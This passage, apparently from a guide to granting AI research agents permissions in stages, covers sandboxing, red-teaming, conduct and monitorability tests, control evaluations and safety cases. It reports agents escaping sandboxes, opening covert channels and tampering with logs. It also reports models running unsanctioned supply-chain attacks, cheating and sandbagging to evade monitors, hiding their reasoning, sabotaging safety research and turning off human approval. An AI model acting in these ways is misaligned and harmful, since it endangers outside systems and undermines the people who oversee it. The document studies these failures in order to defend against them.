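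The policy makes training less realistic. OpenAI concedes that live access is useful for teaching models to browse and acquire other web skills, IANS reports. A saved page may be out of date, and a saved shop or booking site doesn't respond to the agent's clicks unless somebody has built a working imitation. The agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could have done much of its reading offline, but it could not have rented GPUs or sent its drafts to outside reviewers. Nobody yet knows how well the approach works compared with training on the open internet, according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*.

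Gaps in the saved web could also make agents more likely to try to get out of the sandbox. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run a spreadsheet task that required files it could not reach without the internet. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break into the package service to get outside access. Developers who run agents offline therefore have to check that the saved material includes everything each task needs.

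Another possible drawback is that an agent that is used to a saved copy of the web may mistake the live web for a copy. Mythos 5 made a similar mistake after being told in its prompt that it was in a simulation. A developer should look for such mistakes before giving the agent live access, although that case doesn't show that offline training causes them.

OpenAI intends to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company has not described what those improvements would look like. The plan falls short of a gate because it does not specify in advance what evidence would justify restoring access. Without such criteria, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether OpenAI restores access because its safeguards have improved or because offline training has become inconvenient.

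### What OpenAI found when it attacked its own sandbox

OpenAI red-teamed the rebuilt system by having teams of its most cyber-capable models attack it. The test used hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of text models read and write, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Exame reports that researchers gave the attacking models code and hints, so the models had more help than they would in an ordinary training run.

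OpenAI had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard quotes the company as saying that the red-teaming agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited forms of internet access. Agents also escaped from virtual machines and found hidden ways to communicate between machines that were supposed to be isolated from each other. OpenAI fixed flaws, tightened its network limits and informed the suppliers of the affected software.

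The exercise did not find a route to the internet that agents "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", according to the statement in ETV Bharat. This is reassuring about the system as a whole but is weaker evidence about isolation alone, because there may still be routes that were hard to exploit or that the monitors would have noticed. If the monitors were switched off or overloaded, the same sandbox would be less safe.

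The result also applies only to the models that took part. OpenAI accepts that more capable models may find other weaknesses, and it has reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming. It also includes such tests in the safety cases (structured arguments that an activity is acceptably safe) it uses to make decisions about frontier training.

A small company can't copy the exercise at full scale, because 300 billion tokens would cost $600,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million. But it can copy Anthropic's cheaper practice of having the model try to escape before the first task. Connecting fewer services to the sandbox also helps, because the company then has fewer to test.

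### Whether to disconnect the machines altogether

A developer could go further and physically separate the machines from every outside network, which is called an air gap. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that this would be a very heavy burden because research teams would have to work inside the data centres, "in Iowa or somewhere around the world", as UNN quotes him. He doubts that the added security would justify that burden for a company that did this alone.

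An anonymous OpenAI security engineer similarly objects that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments in which models train. The engineer still considers sandboxing a tractable problem, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Neither Adler nor the engineer estimates the cost, so their case rests on their knowledge of how a large AI company works.

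The alternative is partial isolation, with monitoring to catch whatever gets through. OpenAI has some evidence that monitoring can do this. When it replayed the July incident through its new monitors, they raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

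But an alert only helps if somebody acts on it in time. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Exame reports that the run nevertheless continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop failed. A delay that long would still have left time to stop the agents in July, which took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face, but it would have been too long for Mythos 5's malicious package, which had run on 15 systems within about an hour.

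Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An air gap would be the strongest control, but it would still leave some risks. Agents on a disconnected cluster could exchange messages, waste computing power or interfere with their records. In July, agents tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt. People would also have to carry the results out of the cluster, and those results may include harmful code. A developer with an air gap would therefore still need monitoring and review.

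Adler's objection is fairly convincing for a company with thousands of researchers, though the possible harm could be large enough to justify even that expense. It hardly applies to Stage 0 of the running example, which uses little computing and where people already review everything. If the company has its own copy of the model, it can disconnect the computer, though this is somewhat inconvenient. If it rents the model from a developer, it needs one connection to that developer's service and should block everything else.

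### A checklist for Stage 0

The company in the running example could require the following before the agent's first task:

- The agent runs under a restricted account in its own virtual machine, which holds no passwords or keys for other systems.
- The virtual machine and the company's network each block outgoing traffic, and the agent cannot change either setting. If the model runs elsewhere, both allow only that connection, and its key stays outside the sandbox.
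- Somebody tests both blocks before every task, since a setting that was right last week may have changed.
- A person copies in the papers, datasets and software packages that the task needs. The agent has no package service and no storage in common with other agents.
- Somebody confirms that the agent can complete the task with those materials. The instructions tell it to stop and report if it cannot.
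- The instructions also state what the agent must not do, even where the sandbox should make it impossible.
- A program outside the virtual machine enforces the limit of 8 GPU-hours and a separate limit on elapsed time.
- The logs and the code that grades the work are stored where the agent cannot change them.
- The model has tried to escape from a copy of the sandbox under supervision, and the company has fixed what it found. The company repeats this whenever it changes the model.
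- One named person can shut the machine down at any hour without asking for approval.
- Reviewers open the agent's files in an isolated environment, and nobody runs its code elsewhere until a person has read it.

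## Testing the agent and its safeguards before each step

At the end of Stage 0, the company in the running example has to decide whether its agent may read the repository and propose changes. The agent's record in the sandbox can't show how it would use permissions it hasn't had yet, so the company needs other evidence too.

Five kinds of evidence can help at a gate. The table lists the question each kind helps answer, with an example for the gate to Stage 2, where the agent would start merging changes and launching jobs.

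| Evidence | Question | Example for the gate to Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What could the agent do if it tried? | Could it use its cluster account to reach other systems? |
| Conduct test | What does it do when a rule stands in its way? | Does it stop when a job would exceed the budget? |
| Monitorability test | If it misbehaved, could an overseer tell? | Does the monitor notice a falsified result? |
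| Control evaluation | Would the safeguards prevent harm if the agent tried to cause it? | Would they stop an agent that was trying to sabotage the training code? |
| Supervised trial use | What goes wrong that nobody thought to test? | What do reviewers find when a person approves every merge and every job? |

### Capability tests

A capability test can show whether an agent is good enough at a job to justify giving it the permission, and whether it could get past the limits that contain it.

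OpenAI ran tests of both kinds on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra solved 78% of 41 debugging problems that came from the company's own research and had taken experienced researchers hours or days. In another test, the model had to exploit flaws in 22 pieces of software modelled on parts of OpenAI's internal systems. Astra succeeded on ten of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one. OpenAI says its security does not rest on this software alone. A company that did rely on one such program would have become much less safe by switching from Sol to Astra.

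The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests AI models, saw an even sharper jump. It spent five months building a simulated company network with no planted way in and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network was easier to break into than a real one in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that it had automated defences but nobody responding to the attack, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, a developer that had watched Sol fail every time could have drawn the wrong conclusion about its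 successor, so a capability result should no longer be considered valid once the model changes.

The test result also depends on how much computing power, time and money the agent can use. AISI found that raising the usual cap on computing power changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve. If the company tests its agent for two hours and then lets it run for three days at Stage 3, the test may miss much of what the agent can do. The company should give the agent at least as much time and money in the test as it will have in the next stage.

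Tests that measure ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, such as METR's, become unstable near the top of their range. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks in the set, the resulting time horizon is little more than a lower bound on its ability, and a few extra successes or failures can change it by hours. Applying a rule such as "agents with a time horizon above ten hours may not use the cluster" would then depend on the results of a handful of tasks. The company would do better to use pass rates on tasks like those in the next stage.

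Cheating can inflate an agent's test score. Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Someone therefore has to review how the agent reached its answers before treating a high score as evidence of skill.

A score can also be too low because the agent is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbags without being told to. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did. A low score is therefore a poor reason to grant a permission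 that is safe only if the agent is unable to misuse it.

### Conduct tests

A conduct test gives the agent a task that would be easier to finish by breaking a rule, then measures how often the agent breaks it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent stays within its authorised scope. The agent has to solve a hard cybersecurity challenge. Previous attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other language models simulate all the systems the agent contacts, so nothing it does affects the real world. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the programs that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

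AISI counted how often models completed supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers.

Similar behaviour had already occurred outside a simulation. AISI had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

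The wording of the task made a large difference. In AISI's pre-release testing, reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions therefore take little effort and are worth having, though 0.4% is still too high for an agent that does 200 equally tempting tasks a day. The 12% is also well below the 29.2% that AISI published later, so a developer shouldn't treat any of these rates as a fixed property of the model.

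Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The company in the running example should therefore refuse permission requests by default at Stage 3, when the agent may ask at night and nobody is there to answer.

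Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's own conduct tests. In one test, the agent met a barrier during its work, such as an "access denied" message, that it should have respected. Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

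It isn't clear why Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's tests and worse on AISI's. Its worse results on AISI's tests may partly reflect greater skill, since AISI's figures count completed attacks and a better hacker completes more of the attacks it starts. Training may also have helped Astra on the planted-target test. OpenAI wrote that test after the Hugging Face incident and reports that it created no training tasks to match it, but Astra's training did penalise cheating elsewhere. A developer that used only OpenAI's tests at a gate would have seen an improvement and missed the attacks AISI found. Developers need tests from more than one source, and should give most weight to the worst result in a situation the new permission could create.

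A third approach is to have the agent continue real tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier agents, stopped each one before the final turn, and had Astra and Sol continue from there with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing tests. Astra gave the helper far more permissions than the job needed and turned off the requirement that a person approve each action.

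Astra's 34 flags amount to a rate of 0.063%. At 200 tasks a day, that would mean about one serious flag every eight days. The estimate is rough because each simulation covered only the end of a task and the monitor may have missed some cases. But it comes from the kind of work a research agent would do, so it is more useful at the gate to Stage 2 than a rate from a hacking test.

### How much a clean record proves

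Suppose the company runs 300 conduct tests and the agent passes them all. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, its chance of passing all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, the 95% upper bound *p* after *n* clean tests solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and is roughly 3/*n*.

If an agent completes 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence, which means up to two failures a day at 200 tasks a day. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound falls to about 0.1%, or up to one failure every five days on average. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each test, 300 tests take 75 hours to check and 3,000 take 750 hours.

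A 0.1% rate of faulty changes may be fine on an experiment branch, where the company can undo them. But suppose a failure would be irreversible, and the company wants to keep the chance of even one below 10% over 30 days. The agent does 6,000 tasks in that time, so its failure rate has to be below about 0.0018%, and the company would need about 170,000 tests without a failure to show this. No company with a few reviewers can run that many tests, so it has to make such a failure impossible or withhold the permission.

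These calculations assume that the tests are independent. If the company wrote ten scenarios and made 30 versions of each by changing names and numbers, the agent may handle all the versions of a scenario in the same way. The 300 tests then count as only ten, and the upper bound is about 26%.

They also assume that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the true failure rate could be 2% even after 300 tests with no recorded failures.

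The tests must also resemble the work the agent will do. Astra failed twice in 500 runs with explicit instructions, but AISI counted 60 failures when the instructions were vaguer. The first result would have been a poor guide to how Astra behaved with vaguer instructions. A company whose researchers write hasty instructions should test the agent with similar ones.

Repeated testing can also make a passing result less reliable. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing any one batch of 300. If the company makes a small change after every failed batch and tries again, and none of the changes helps, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten batches. The gate should therefore require a record of every batch, including the failed ones.

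### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in each. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and usually measure it by counting how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had three days to examine a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning often showed awareness of the evaluation. Across Apollo's tests, this awareness appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples at the second-highest reasoning setting that Apollo reported and 50.6% at the highest. For GPT-5.5,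 it appeared in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest setting.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, describes this as the testers telling OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. That slightly overstates Apollo's conclusion, which was about what its own tests could establish. But 80,000 Hours is right that the tests did not settle whether Astra was safe, and a gate that took the 17 failures in 10,000 at face value would have relied on evidence that the testers considered weak.

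A Bayesian calculation, which updates the probability of each explanation as evidence comes in, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose, using invented figures, that before testing the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is strategic, meaning that it always behaves well in tests but may not elsewhere. The company also thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is careless and fails 1% of tasks in any setting, and a 60% chance that it is sound and never fails.

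The agent then passes 300 tests. A strategic or sound agent was certain to pass them all, while a careless one had a 4.9% chance. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of passing every test gives 0.1, 0.0147 and 0.6. Dividing each by their total, 0.7147, gives the new probabilities.

| Kind of agent | Before testing | After 300 clean tests | After 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
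| Strategic | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| Careless | 30% | 2% | almost 0% |
| Sound | 60% | 84% | 86% |

The company has almost ruled out that the agent is careless, but the probability that it is strategic has gone up. Another 2,700 tests hardly change that probability, because strategic and sound agents pass them equally often. Anyone who thinks 10% is too high a starting probability for a strategic agent can use 1% and add the other nine percentage points to the probability that the agent is sound. The probability of a strategic agent still rises, to about 1.4% after 300 tests.

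The calculation applies even if the agent has no hidden plan. The word "strategic" suggests one, which many people will find far-fetched, and OpenAI's monitor did not classify any of Astra's actions in the coding simulation as part of a broader misaligned plan. But a model may have learned to take more care when a task looks like a test, and its clean record would then be just as poor a guide to its ordinary work.

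Evaluation awareness can also make an agent look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes identified mistakes in it. It may have attacked partly because it believed nobody would get hurt. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its results, but warns that the model could still attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. The company can't dismiss a failure because the agent thought it was in a simulation, since Mythos 5 also thought so while it was attacking real systems.

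### Making the tests harder to recognise

If a strategic agent sometimes mistakes a test for real work and misbehaves, a clean test record is evidence that the agent isn't strategic. Suppose a strategic agent would slip in this way in 1% of tests. After 300 clean tests, the probability that the agent is strategic falls from 14% to about 0.8%. If it would slip in only 0.1% of tests, the probability falls only to about 11%. How far the company can trust a clean record therefore depends on how well the agent can recognise tests, and the company should state what it assumes about this when it decides whether to move to the next step.

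Tests built from real work seem harder for models to recognise as tests. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, far less than in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that Astra doesn't behave better only because it recognises the test. However, the simulation was still recognisable to some extent. Sol showed awareness in 2.8% of cases, while the rate in the original work was only 0.76%.

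All these figures are based only on what a model writes down. An agent that recognises a test without mentioning it would appear unaware, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol does.

### Monitorability tests

Reading a model's reasoning is another way to tell a strategic agent from a sound one, since the two may reach the same answer for different reasons. Many models write out a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before answering or acting. Monitorability tests measure how much a monitor can learn from this text.

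OpenAI tests how easily a model can be monitored by giving it a task and then asking a second model, the monitor, a question about what it did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The monitor sees the chain of thought, the actions, or both, and OpenAI compares its answers with the facts. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from the chain of thought alone, and generally also when the monitor saw both, but easier from actions alone. OpenAI attributes most of the decline in monitorability to shorter chains of thought that often leave out what the monitor needs.

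Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can't follow such rules probably can't disguise its reasoning, so low scores had been reassuring. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote substantially less.

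AISI found that Astra, with no written reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol's limit was under four minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the result holds, a monitor that depends on the chain of thought could miss misbehaviour that requires a fair amount of planning.

Looking only at an agent's reports is worse. In a test of whether models sabotage AI safety research, AISI compared the models' private reasoning with what they told users. In 65% of cases where the earlier steps of a task already contained reasoning about sabotage and Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match how it presented its work. The figure was 5–8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why.

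Before moving the agent to the next stage, the company should test the monitor it will use there, and that monitor should see both the agent's reasoning and its actions. In one OpenAI test, Astra attacked a planted target as instructed, and a monitor with full access caught every successful attack. The company also has to repeat the test for each new model, because the monitor that worked on Sol was less informative about Astra.

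OpenAI released Astra despite the decline, arguing that it was better aligned than Sol. This argument is uncomfortable because when a model becomes harder to monitor, the developer has to rely more on its good conduct in tests, and Astra also recognised tests more often than its predecessors. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that both main ways of checking a model have begun to break down.

Developers could look for evidence that depends less on a model's written output. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring, which reads the numerical states inside a model as it works. The company already uses a similar method to catch users who seek dangerous information, but that does not prove the method can detect an agent that behaves well only during a test, which is a different problem.

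### Control evaluations

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards would prevent harm even if the agent tried to cause it. The developer has a model attempt something harmful in an isolated copy of the real set-up and checks whether the monitors, limits and people stop it in time. The evaluation does not measure whether the agent would ever try to cause harm, so it is equally useful whether the agent is strategic, careless or sound.

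In tests described in its system card, OpenAI gave Astra ordinary coding work in reconstructed versions of the company's systems, along with a secret instruction to sabotage them. A specialised monitor that saw the whole record caught nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI's production system did less well, because Astra sometimes kept an incident from receiving the top priority, the level at which the system alerts the security team. The second result matters more for deciding whether to move an agent to the next stage, because the production system will monitor the agent at that stage.

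The benefit depends on whether the company acts when the safeguards catch an attempt. Suppose there is a 14% chance that the agent is strategic, as in the table, and the safeguards catch 95% of attempts. If the company withdraws the agent's access the first time it catches one, the chance that a strategic agent does harm is 5%, and the overall risk is 0.14 × 0.05, or 0.7%. If a strategic agent can make 20 independent attempts because nobody acts on the alerts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 64%, and the overall risk is about 9%.

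A control evaluation can still make safeguards look more effective than they are, because it covers only the attacks that somebody tried, and a model playing the attacker could sandbag by deliberately attacking less well than it can. The developer can reduce this problem by using different models and skilled people as attackers. AISI has a team that stress-tests AI companies' internal monitors, which also makes the results less dependent on a developer's view of its own work.

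The company doesn't need a control evaluation at every gate. At Stage 1, a person must accept each change, so a capability test and some conduct tests may be enough if the reviewers can recognise a harmful change. The first control evaluation fits best before Stage 2, where the agent merges its own changes and people review only 20% of its tasks. The company should repeat the evaluation before Stage 3, because a safeguard that relies on a person reading the day's work may fail when nobody looks for three days.

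### Supervised trial use

All the tests so far cover only situations that somebody thought of in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company let staff use a model that could work on its own for very long periods, the model did things that the existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI noticed because it had limited and monitored the model's use.

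In one failure, the model had conflicting instructions. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's rules and spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox so it could post there. Earlier models had given up. A half-hour test would have recorded no escape by the new model either.

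OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, a fault that short tests can't reveal. The company in the running example therefore can't move its agent to Stage 3 on the basis of two-hour tasks alone. It also needs trial projects lasting several days, with a person watching. It can turn any failures it finds into new tests, as OpenAI did.

OpenAI later made limited use a regular step. Before its staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass an alignment evaluation and go through an initial period of restricted deployment.

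Unlike the other tests, trial use can cause real damage, so it should start only after the agent has passed them, and with permissions the company can easily take back. For Stage 2, the agent could merge changes into a branch that nobody else uses, while a person approves each job on the cluster. At 20 tasks a day, this would give the company 300 real tasks in 15 days.

But a clean trial, like a clean test, doesn't rule out a failure rate of 1%, and an agent that knows a person is approving every step may behave better than it would later. The company can partly correct for this by continuing to review a random sample of tasks after the trial, without letting the agent know which ones are in it.

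## Deciding whether to approve a step

Suppose the agent in the running example has passed 300 conduct tests, and the company's safeguards have caught 38 of 40 sabotage attempts in a control evaluation. One manager may think this is more than enough for Stage 2 while another thinks it is far too little, perhaps because the first is thinking of a ruined experiment and the second of a corrupted training system. To settle the disagreement, the company has to write down what the results need to prove.

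### From test results to a written claim

To decide whether to approve a step, the company can use a safety case, a structured argument that begins with a claim. The claim should be specific enough that people can say what would refute it. For example, the company could claim that it will be able to undo within a day any damage the agent does during its first 30 days at Stage 2. "The agent is safe" is too vague.

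The argument then needs to include reasons why the evidence supports the claim. Catching 38 of 40 attempts is relevant only if those attempts resemble what the agent could do at Stage 2. This result also leaves a good deal of doubt, since safeguards that miss 15% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of catching at least 38 of 40. The company can respond by setting conditions, such as allowing fewer tasks or requiring more review.

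Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the step, so the agent keeps its current permissions if the evidence is weak.

Reviewers can approve a step in full, approve part of it, hold it or refuse it. OpenAI used two of these options after the Hugging Face incident, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company had paused research-cluster workloads that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way of running code and assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume, which amounts to partial approval. It also held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs and evaluations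 had produced more evidence of alignment.

Approvers who put a step on hold should state what evidence is missing, or the hold will probably end when people lose patience. If they approve only some of the requested permissions, they have to judge the reduced set as a whole.

### Three kinds of argument

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider how a developer could argue that a system won't cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They break the risk into three factors:

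P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

A developer can argue that any of these factors is small. Balesni and colleagues don't expect the formula to give reliable numbers, but it shows which factor each piece of evidence relates to.

An inability argument holds that the system can't scheme, or that it couldn't cause the harm even if nobody tried to stop it. This is the simplest argument to make, but it holds only until the next model. It also depends on detecting when a model underperforms on purpose, and OpenAI thinks it probably couldn't do that reliably with GPT-6 Astra.

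A control argument is the claim, based on evidence from control evaluations, that the safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system tried to get around them. This evidence is relevant to the last factor in the formula.

An alignment argument is a reason to think the system is unlikely to scheme even if it could. Balesni and colleagues use such arguments only as support, because they consider the science too immature for a safety case to depend mainly on them. OpenAI relied more heavily on this kind of argument when it released Astra despite the decline in monitorability.

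For Stage 2, the control argument is the most promising, because an agent that merges code can do damage, and a clean test record is weak evidence of alignment if the agent recognises tests. But a control argument fails if the monitors can't follow what the agent is doing. OpenAI also seems to prioritise monitorability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit, and the criteria for the first limit would focus on monitorability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the requirement.

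### The critique from safety engineering

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the method.

Their main objection is that AI safety cases focus on deployment, when the developer argues that a system is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. In aerospace, a system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing whether a propeller can withstand a bird strike is only one step in that process.

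Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases often skip the risk assessment that should come first. Safety engineers list what could go wrong, assess and control each risk, and decide how much risk is acceptable. Without that work, a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do. They cite one framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

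The critique is a little harsh on the earlier work, since Balesni and colleagues state that their arguments should apply throughout a system's life, including training and internal use. The comparison with aerospace also has limits, because AI developers understand why a model behaves as it does much less well than engineers understand why a propeller holds together. The safety argument for an AI agent will therefore have to rely more on tests than the one for an aircraft. Developers should still list the hazards, which takes little effort.

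As a remedy, Feakins and colleagues propose a case that runs from the start of development until the system is retired. The company in the running example would open it before Stage 0. One entry might cover the agent altering the code that grades its work. The acceptable frequency is zero, the safeguard is a fixed copy of the code that the agent can't write to, and the evidence is a control evaluation in which a model tries to change that copy. Another entry might cover the agent merging a faulty change into an experiment branch, which the company could tolerate every week. The company would update the entries at each gate, after each incident and whenever it changed the model.

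### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In its September guidelines, OpenAI writes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so a run could meet the guidelines without one. OpenAI says the documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, partly because each new level of AI capability brings unpredictable complexity.

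According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They therefore answer only part of the objection from safety engineering. The argument begins during training but stops before the model gets wider access, and Feakins and colleagues specifically criticise splitting a case into separate parts for each phase.

The technical safeguards fall under alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, OpenAI recommends that agents and people check the training data, that graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and that developers track evaluation awareness and halt progress when it reaches set thresholds. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for its reasoning could learn to write whatever scored well, which would make the reasoning useless for monitoring.

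To test containment, developers should use checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved from the training runs themselves, to attack their own sandboxes and every service the model could access. Monitoring should catch nearly all misaligned actions, and OpenAI recommends automatic pauses for serious alerts.

The guidelines also call for dissents before a run, in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and write down why. This lets a doubtful engineer object without accusing anyone of being careless.

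### Who can veto a run

Several senior managers should review the safety case for a run, and each should be able to veto it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. OpenAI names the head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run are also responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident. This counts in their performance reviews, which gives the research team its own reason to get the safety work right.

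These vetoes are stronger than the powers of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that recommends safeguards for deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

Giving three approvers a veto helps more when they judge independently. If each has a 60% chance of spotting an unsafe run, three independent approvers would all miss it in 0.4³, or 6.4%, of cases. If two of them follow the third, all three would miss it in 40% of cases. Vetoes also block some safe runs. If each approver wrongly rejects 10% of safe runs, three independent approvers would block 27% of them.

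There is some reason to doubt the independence of OpenAI's head of safety. In July the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain, then the interim head of safety systems, was to report to her, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). If Glaese were responsible for a run, a head of safety who reported to her would have to overrule her own manager to stop it. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that bringing the teams together would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models. That may well be true, but it doesn't make it easier for them to overrule a manager.

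Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that they aren't all held at one level of management. But more approvers won't help much if nobody dares to object. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned. Robinson argues that reformers have to look beyond specific rules and laws to the culture of the companies.

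### Outside assessors

Outsiders can check a safety case without their careers depending on the developer's managers. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the resources assessors may receive include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on the assessment. The terms differ considerably, as thezvi explains in detail.

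| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a review of the monitors awaits agreement on scope |
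| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

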